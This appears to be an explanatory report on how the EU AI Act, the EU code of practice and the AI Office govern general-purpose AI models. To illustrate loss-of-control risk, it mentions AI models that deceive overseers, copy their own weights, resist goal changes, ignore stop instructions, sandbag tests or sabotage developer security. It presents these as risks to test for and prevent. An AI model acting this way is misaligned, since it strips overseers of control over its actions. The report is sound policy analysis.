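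These criticisms deserve weight, partly because they go against the interests of some of the assessors' funders. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it came out. The study's survey is weaker evidence than its reading of the reports. The researchers gathered its 110 responses through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. About half the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail, and the wider AI community probably knows less.

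Version 2.0 fixes a few of the problems. Bogen and colleagues had recommended more structured questions and separate guidance for developers and deployers, and the OECD has introduced both. They also wanted readers to be able to filter reports by the type and size of organisation, but the website can be searched only by keyword, country and reporting period. The questions have also changed so much that it will be difficult to compare a company's 2025 and 2026 reports, which would be the most direct way to see whether its practices had improved.

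Companies in the first round of reporting strongly objected to any ranking of reports because it could penalize honesty and discourage participation. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admitted a failure could rank below one that hid it. But if readers can't tell good reports from bad ones, a company with strong safeguards gains little from describing them.

Independent checks would help with this by letting honest companies prove their claims. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who the auditor was and what they found. CAIDP welcomed the first reports but urged G7 leaders to turn the code's principles into enforceable law, including a duty to shut down AI systems that evade human control.

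The EU has made risk assessment and incident reporting legal duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The G7 has not done so, and the OECD has no power to demand a company's test results or to fine it for a false answer.

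## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act sets two levels of legal duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Every provider must document its models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market before that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

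The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that ignores them risks enforcement action. However, the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Two compute thresholds

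It is hard to check whether a model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so the Commission looks first at how much computation was used to train it. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data takes roughly this much computation.

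The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. A model below the compute threshold still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The Act itself sets the second threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text from July 2026, the law presumes that a model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model on that scale cost tens of millions of euros.

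### Working out a model's compute

For many language models, a provider can estimate the figure with one line of arithmetic:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training algorithm performs about four more per parameter to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The table applies the formula to two invented models and to two real ones that the Commission describes without naming.

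| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above both lines, presumed to have systemic risk |
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² FLOP | Below both lines |
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² FLOP | Below both lines |
| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | Above the general-purpose line only |

The smallest model in the table, with 7 billion parameters, crosses the first threshold because its developer trained it on so much data. About 2.4 trillion tokens would have been enough. Its provider could not safely rely on this calculation alone, because the Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data are general-purpose.

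The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. A provider can instead estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a model used 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, which at 50% utilisation comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error for either method.

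For the systemic-risk threshold, a provider must add up all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It does not have to count safety tests or failed experiments.

A developer also does not have to count the training of a larger "parent" model when it distils that model's abilities into a smaller one. This leaves a gap, because a developer could spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a parent model, keep it in-house and sell only a much smaller descendant. If the descendant's own training and data generation stayed under 10²⁵ FLOP, the presumption would not apply to it, no matter how much it had learned from its parent.

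### Duties on every provider

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including when rights holders have opted out of text and data mining;
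- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to buy a separate licence. The provider may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

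The model must also be free in a broad sense. The exemption does not apply if users can reach the model only through the provider's own website and the provider shows them paid advertisements there. It also does not apply if the provider collects users' personal data for anything other than the model's security.

Even a provider of a fully open model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, since releasing weights reveals little about that data. The open-model exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. That makes sense for safety, because openness lets outsiders study a model but does not stop them from misusing it.

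### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Developers plan their computing budgets well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts, which means it can learn of a model before it has been trained. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it.

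The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. Because "high-impact" means comparable to the most advanced models, the standard rises as those models improve, and a provider well behind them has a stronger case each year. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, since the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk and not as proof that there is none. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

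The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent experts (a separate body from the UN Panel). The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the compute, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Another criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the market, which is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

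### Added duties for models with systemic risk

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

- **Evaluate the model**, using state-of-the-art methods that include adversarial testing.
- **Assess and mitigate systemic risks** at EU level, including their sources.
- **Report serious incidents** and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers.
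- **Protect the model and its physical infrastructure** with adequate cybersecurity.

The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run, and that the provider must assess and mitigate the model's risks from then on. Later fine-tuning by the same provider is part of that lifecycle and does not create a new model, so the provider must also assess the risks of updates made after release.

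Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a provider must run or how much risk is too much. The EU code of practice supplies much of that detail, although providers may show compliance by other adequate means.

### When someone else modifies a model

Many companies adapt a general-purpose AI model that somebody else built. A bank might train one further on its own documents. The Commission regards the bank as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

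For the 400-billion-parameter model in the table, the limit would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or training on about five trillion more tokens, which very few banks will do. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model.

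A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model and must notify the Commission.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level. More importantly, compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model may take only a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The Commission could still argue that the change significantly altered the systemic risk, but the numerical test would not detect it.

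### How the rules reach foreign companies

The Act applies to foreign providers once they place a model on the EU market. They can do this by selling access online, building the model into an app or uploading the weights for download in the EU, even for free.

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market, unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for the authorities and answers their questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office. This gives the EU a contact within its territory, but not control over the developer's laboratories.

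The rules can also apply to a developer that never deals with a European customer. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Spain. The European Commission considers the American developer to be the model's provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If the Canadian firm still sells the app in Spain, it becomes the provider and has to document a model that it did not train and may know little about. Such a firm would probably choose another model or stay out of the EU.

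### Models used only inside a developer

Developers often use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate by METR, an independent AI evaluator, that developers' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models. The latest, from November, scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

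A model can cause harm without reaching a customer, for instance if it sabotages its developer's security or speeds up the development of more dangerous models. If the developer later sells the model in the EU, the developer's duties cover the model's whole lifecycle, including the period when it was only used internally. It is much less clear which duties apply to a model that the developer never sells, or has not yet decided to sell.

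The AI Act covers an AI system when a provider puts it into service in the EU, including for the provider's "own use", but it covers a general-purpose AI model only when a provider places it on the market. On a plain reading, a model that stays inside the company has not been placed on the market, so the Act does not cover it.

Pistillo argues that the Act could still apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. A model needs software, tools and permissions before it can write code or run experiments, so a developer that wants to use one internally will usually build it into an AI system. Under recital 97 of the Act's preamble, a model that its provider builds into its own system counts as placed on the market once that system is in service. The Act could therefore cover the model behind an internal coding agent that staff use in an EU office.

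Two exemptions could cover AI that a company uses only internally. The Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and a company could describe an agent that helps train its next model in those terms. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

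Pistillo's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, since the Act was meant to cover the most capable models. But his reading relies heavily on a recital, and recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not create duties. It is also unclear whether training a future commercial model is "essential" to providing a product. Pistillo calls the matter an open question, and the Court of Justice may have to settle it.

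Even under the broad reading, the Act applies only if there is some link to the EU, such as staff in Europe who use the system or its output. A developer that used both only in California would have a strong argument that the Act did not apply. California's Senate Bill 53 is clearer than the Act. It expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

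### Algorithmic progress and the 10²⁵ line

A fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable as developers learn to get more from the same computation. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at first would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ after one year and 4 × 10²⁴ after two. A new model with that capability would then be below the EU's threshold but no less dangerous.

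Something like this had already happened by 2024. Scher noted in a forum post that Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight Chinese model, slightly outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had used far more compute. Meta's model was close in size to the 400-billion-parameter example in the table, so it was well above the compute threshold. Qwen's developers trained Qwen2.5-72B on about 18 trillion tokens, which works out to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold.

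More recently, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of training progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with much less, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*).

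This is a serious problem for a threshold of 10²⁶, which Anthropic had called a starting point when it supported California's law, but less so for the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to bring more Claude models under regulation and to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation somewhat more credible. But the disclosure does not show whether any leading model has already fallen below 10²⁵, and further gains in efficiency will make that more likely.

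Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses after release. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that AI laws assumed larger training runs were the route to better models, while companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model uses more computation on each answer. This objection still applies because the Act counts only computation before deployment. OpenAI's figures show large gains during 2026 in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which weakens Caputo's suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits.

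### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for keeping the compute threshold is that a provider knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but can measure capabilities only once there is a model to test. Compute is also a single number that is fairly easy to estimate. And because large training runs are expensive, most universities and start-ups stay below the threshold.

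Replacing it would not be simple. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set shared limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan replied that this measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. IT之家 reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than both and scored 137, so a limit on loss could have applied to it but not to the more capable o3.

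Compute is a somewhat better measure in this case, because a provider must include reinforcement learning in its total. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss is also hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the data and on how a developer divides text into tokens.

Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and external auditors working inside the companies. A regulator would learn far more from these than from a FLOP count. But most of them come too late to help the regulator choose which training runs to examine, so they suit the second stage of a review better than the first.

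The Act already allows for such a second stage, since the Commission can designate models below the threshold and must update the threshold when necessary. But the Act gives the Commission a weak way of finding those models, because the Commission reads it as currently requiring providers to notify only when a model meets the compute thresholds. A developer that built a leading model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have no duty to report it, and the Commission would have to discover the model itself. Lowering the threshold would cover that developer, but also many providers of ordinary models. Article 51 also lets the Commission add benchmarks, and a duty to report high scores on dangerous capabilities would be more precise than a lower threshold.

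## The EU code of practice on safety and security

The European Commission published the EU code of practice on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

### Why a voluntary code sits under a binding law

Every provider must obey the Act, whether or not it signs the code. Signing gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

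A provider that doesn't sign has to design its own method and persuade the AI Office that it works. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that such a provider can also expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in more detail.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory has broken the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing a "presumption of conformity" for providers that follow the code.

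### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in October 2024. Nine of them, including Safety Report chair Yoshua Bengio, wrote the safety and security chapter. They published drafts in November, December and March, according to Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice* (2025). Companies, researchers and civil society groups commented on the drafts through surveys and working groups, and providers also had their own workshops.

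Under the final text, companies give the AI Office full reports but have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Smaller companies may report in less detail. However, the Commission refused several technology companies' request to delay the AI Act by two years, according to Verdict's *Meta declines to sign EU AI code of practice* (2025).

Civil society groups that wanted outside scrutiny gained a requirement for independent testing and protection for the testers against retaliation. Groups concerned about discrimination or privacy gained less, because providers must consider these risks but don't always have to assess them in full. Protection for whistleblowers is also weak, since the chapter mentions not retaliating against them only as one of seven examples of a healthy risk culture. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's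 *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged gaps in the existing legal protection and urged the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel.

They also explained that they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within a few years, which would bring in many companies that are not at the frontier.

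### Writing a framework

A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework on how it manages systemic risk. In it, the company explains when it will test its models, how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it will add as risk rises and who is responsible. It must also forecast when one of its models will exceed the highest level of risk its existing models have reached.

The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. Because that notification can come before training starts, a company may need a framework while the model is still in training. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy. At least once a year after release, the company must check whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is still adequate.

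If a provider were building an AI agent to run software experiments for days with little supervision, its framework would have to cover loss of control, among other risks.

### Identifying the risks

Samwald and colleagues list four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse:** a model makes it much easier to carry out such an attack, or makes the attack much more harmful.
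- **Loss of control:** people lose control of a model, for instance because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, discrimination, threats to privacy and concentration of power. The provider then checks each risk against the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks that are specific to advanced capabilities and can spread widely through products built on the model. A serious risk can fall outside this definition. For example,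 if a small model could sort job applications as unfairly as a large one, a provider could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities.

For each risk it identifies, the provider writes scenarios of how harm might occur. One scenario might be that the research agent keeps running experiments on the company's computers after an engineer has told it to stop.

### Testing and modelling

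The provider next tests the model, works out how each scenario could unfold and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. For the research agent, testers could give the agent long tasks in an isolated environment, tell it to stop partway through and record how often it does. They would need to measure both what it can do without supervision and what it tends to do.

The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration, since a fixed list of questions could miss unexpected behaviour. Testers must also reduce the chance that a model recognises a test and deliberately performs badly. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

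Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A provider can skip outside testing if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model released before the chapter's publication can serve as a reference, even without a full assessment under the code, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The effect of this allowance is limited because the new model must not score meaningfully higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks.

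The provider may express its final estimate in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Words are easier to defend when evidence is limited, but they make it hard to compare two companies' estimates.

### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

Each signatory sets its own risk tiers. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The provider of the research agent might choose these:

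1. The agent can complete tasks that take a person an hour.
2. It can work for several days without supervision.
3. It can run a whole research project and build improved versions of itself.

The provider must explain why the risk at the agent's current tier is acceptable. The provider must also include a safety margin in case the tests missed a capability, the model improves later or a safeguard fails.

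Under the code, a company may proceed with developing, internally using or releasing a model only if it finds each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The code therefore deals with internal use more directly than the Act does. However, the company does not always have to complete a full assessment until just before release, and it can rely largely on lighter tests until then.

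Loss of control is the hardest of the four risks to judge in this way. At the first tier, the provider can argue that the agent is not capable enough to escape control. At the third tier, the provider would have to rely on its safeguards, and the UN Panel found none that are reliable. Read literally, the code would then require the provider to stop until it had better safeguards.

### Safety and security measures

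Safety measures change how a model behaves or who can use it. A provider can filter training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its output, or release the model to vetted users first. For the research agent, the provider could require human approval before each new experiment. The measures must also withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

Security measures protect the model's weights from theft. At a minimum, the company must plan for insiders and for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This minimum excludes state-backed hackers, but the company must also plan for any other attackers it expects. Insiders include AI models, so the provider of the research agent has to guard against the agent copying its own weights. A model is exempt from the security rules if anyone can already download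 a more capable one.

### The model report and monitoring

The provider must give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. In the report, the provider must justify its decision to proceed, describe what would undermine that justification, and include all relevant test results. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see more than the scores. Finally, it must describe any use of the model to develop or oversee other models, which would be important for the research agent.

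The AI Office does not approve a model before release. If it believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a short interim report first and the full report up to 15 working days later.

After release, the company must keep watching for signs that its assessment was wrong. It gives some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. It must report serious incidents and update the model report if its reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must usually update the report at least every six months.

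In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories how data from real-world use could improve these assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The provider of the research agent could search its logs for cases where the agent ignored an instruction to stop.

### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.

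xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". His second objection has some merit, because Article 55 does not mention free access for outside evaluators. But the code is voluntary, and Meta can still try to satisfy the AI Office in another way. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had not changed its position by late July 2026. Leading Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the Commission's September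 list either.

The number of signatories on the European Commission's list fell from 28 in April 2026 to 21 in September. Eight, including Lawise and Humane Technology, were no longer listed, and one company, AI Studio Delta, had joined. None of the eight was a leading AI developer, so the change had little effect on how many advanced models the code covers.

### Comparison with companies' own safety policies

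Companies had published their own safety policies before the code existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies. Six of them signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and G42 did not sign.

The code builds on these policies. In a talk called *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, compared the code's frameworks to the companies' policies and its model reports to their system cards. The policies also cover some of the same risks as the code. Most deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, according to the Safety Report, and several developers added sections on harmful manipulation in 2025. The policies differ in how they define risk tiers, how often they require tests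 and how far the company would go in an emergency. Some include deleting a model's weights, while others include only pausing development.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the weakness by using known methods.

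The study did not score the code itself, but many of its criticisms concern subjects that the code also covers:

| Subject | What Stelling and colleagues found in company policies | What the code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown risks | Most companies scored near zero | Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour |
| Acceptable risk | Every company scored below 25%, often because of vague terms such as "severe" | Measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks, with reasons |
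| Loss of control | Mostly plans for research in place of specific safeguards | Appropriate safeguards before proceeding if the risk is unacceptable |
| Responsibility | The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0% | Clear responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risk |
| Revisions | Some commitments became weaker without a clear explanation | A record of how and why the framework changed |

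On paper, the code is clearly stricter. However, Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' promises rather than their actions, using a standard that SaferAI had itself helped to develop. A company's safeguards may be better or worse than its policy describes. The code also can't supply loss-of-control safeguards that nobody has invented yet.

Companies were unsure how to apply some of the code's requirements. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the code for giving too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working system. The European Commission has since published more guidance, including *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which has a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility within a company.

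### Should companies set their own risk tiers?

The main objection to the code is that the companies it is meant to restrain decide how much risk is acceptable. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that providers partly set. Companies decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public classification of these choices to make them visible without dictating them.

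Part of her criticism is too harsh, because signatories must justify their tiers to the AI Office and keep records of key decisions. But she is right that the results are hard to compare. One provider could place the research agent in its highest tier while another placed the same agent in its second, and both could give plausible reasons.

There is a good argument for letting companies draft the tiers. They know their models best, and any limit the drafters had fixed in 2025 could already be out of date. The tiers must also be "appropriate", and the AI Office can reject a company's reasoning if it concludes that the company has failed to manage systemic risk as the Act requires. The Office can then demand further safeguards or restrict the model.

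Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a company to release a riskier model because competitors already offer something similar. Each release might add little danger, but if every company reasoned this way, standards would fall across the industry. In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). It had not yet settled on a method for judging whether a competitor's model was as risky.

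The power to reject a company's tiers is a safeguard, but it depends on officials who can quickly challenge a developer's technical judgement. Speed matters because the AI Office may see the full model report only after the model is on sale, or even after its weights are public.

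## Enforcement by the EU AI Office

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. These duties had already applied for a year, during which the AI Office could only ask providers for information and talk to them about how they assess and reduce risk. It can now demand documents and inspect models, and the Commission can order changes, take a model off the EU market or fine its provider.

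The European Commission still calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice and expects to hold more of them, so most disagreements will probably end without a formal case. A single authority handles any that go further, whereas the EU's data protection law relies on 27 national regulators. Christoph notes that critics have called some of these regulators underfunded and inconsistent.

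### What can start a case

The AI Office may learn of a problem from a provider's incident report, from the press or through one of the channels that Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. Engineers, contractors and others who work with a provider can report the provider anonymously through a secure inbox, the dedicated whistleblower channel that the drafters of the EU code of practice had asked for. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider under Article 89 of the AI Act.

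The public also has a complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, so a customer who found a dangerous flaw in a model could not use it to report the provider.

### From a request for documents to a fine

If users reported that an AI agent kept running software experiments after they had told it to stop, the Office would probably begin by requesting documents, such as the provider's test results. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a formal request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. The provider remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers wrote it.

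The Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request, and again before asking for access to the model or for changes to it. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during the dialogue to fix the problem, for instance with a stop control that the agent can't override, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and end the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules.

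If a provider's documents don't answer the AI Office's question, the Office can evaluate the provider's model after consulting the AI Board. *Article 92* also permits an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, even if the provider's documents are sufficient. The European Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the source code.

The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how far this access can go. It may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the testers do. This is sensible, because a provider that could watch the tests could prepare its model for them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission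 looks at any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but it may rule out some of the few people who know how to test frontier models.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation, not just a review of documents, has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The same article allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and does not expressly require an evaluation first. Read literally, the article requires less evidence for removing a model from the market than for ordering a mitigation such as a better stop control, although a court would still expect removal to be proportionate.

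The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so with only initial evidence of an infringement if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. This power appears in the procedural rules but not in Articles 91 to 93, so a provider might well challenge it in court.

### How large the fines can be

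The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit is the higher one for providers with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of turnover.

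A provider can be fined for refusing information, giving misleading answers or denying access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe. Christoph wrongly gives the maximum fine for these offences as 1% of turnover. Article 101 sets it at 3%, the same as for providers' other violations, so a provider cannot reduce its maximum fine by withholding evidence of a violation.

Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. When the Commission sets the amount, it takes into account any commitments the provider made under the EU code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

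### The scientific panel

The EU's scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and can warn it about dangerous models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for choosing them. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. No European country may have more than three members, and at least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.

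The Commission stopped taking applications for the scientific panel in September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on selection of experts for Scientific Panel*. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reported that the Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026. This left the panel two months to prepare for enforcement. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the members' choice for chair. The members also include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped write the code's safety and security chapter, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor and the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser.

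The scientific panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", which it can send to the AI Office under *Article 90* of the EU AI Act. It can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for being classified as a model with systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

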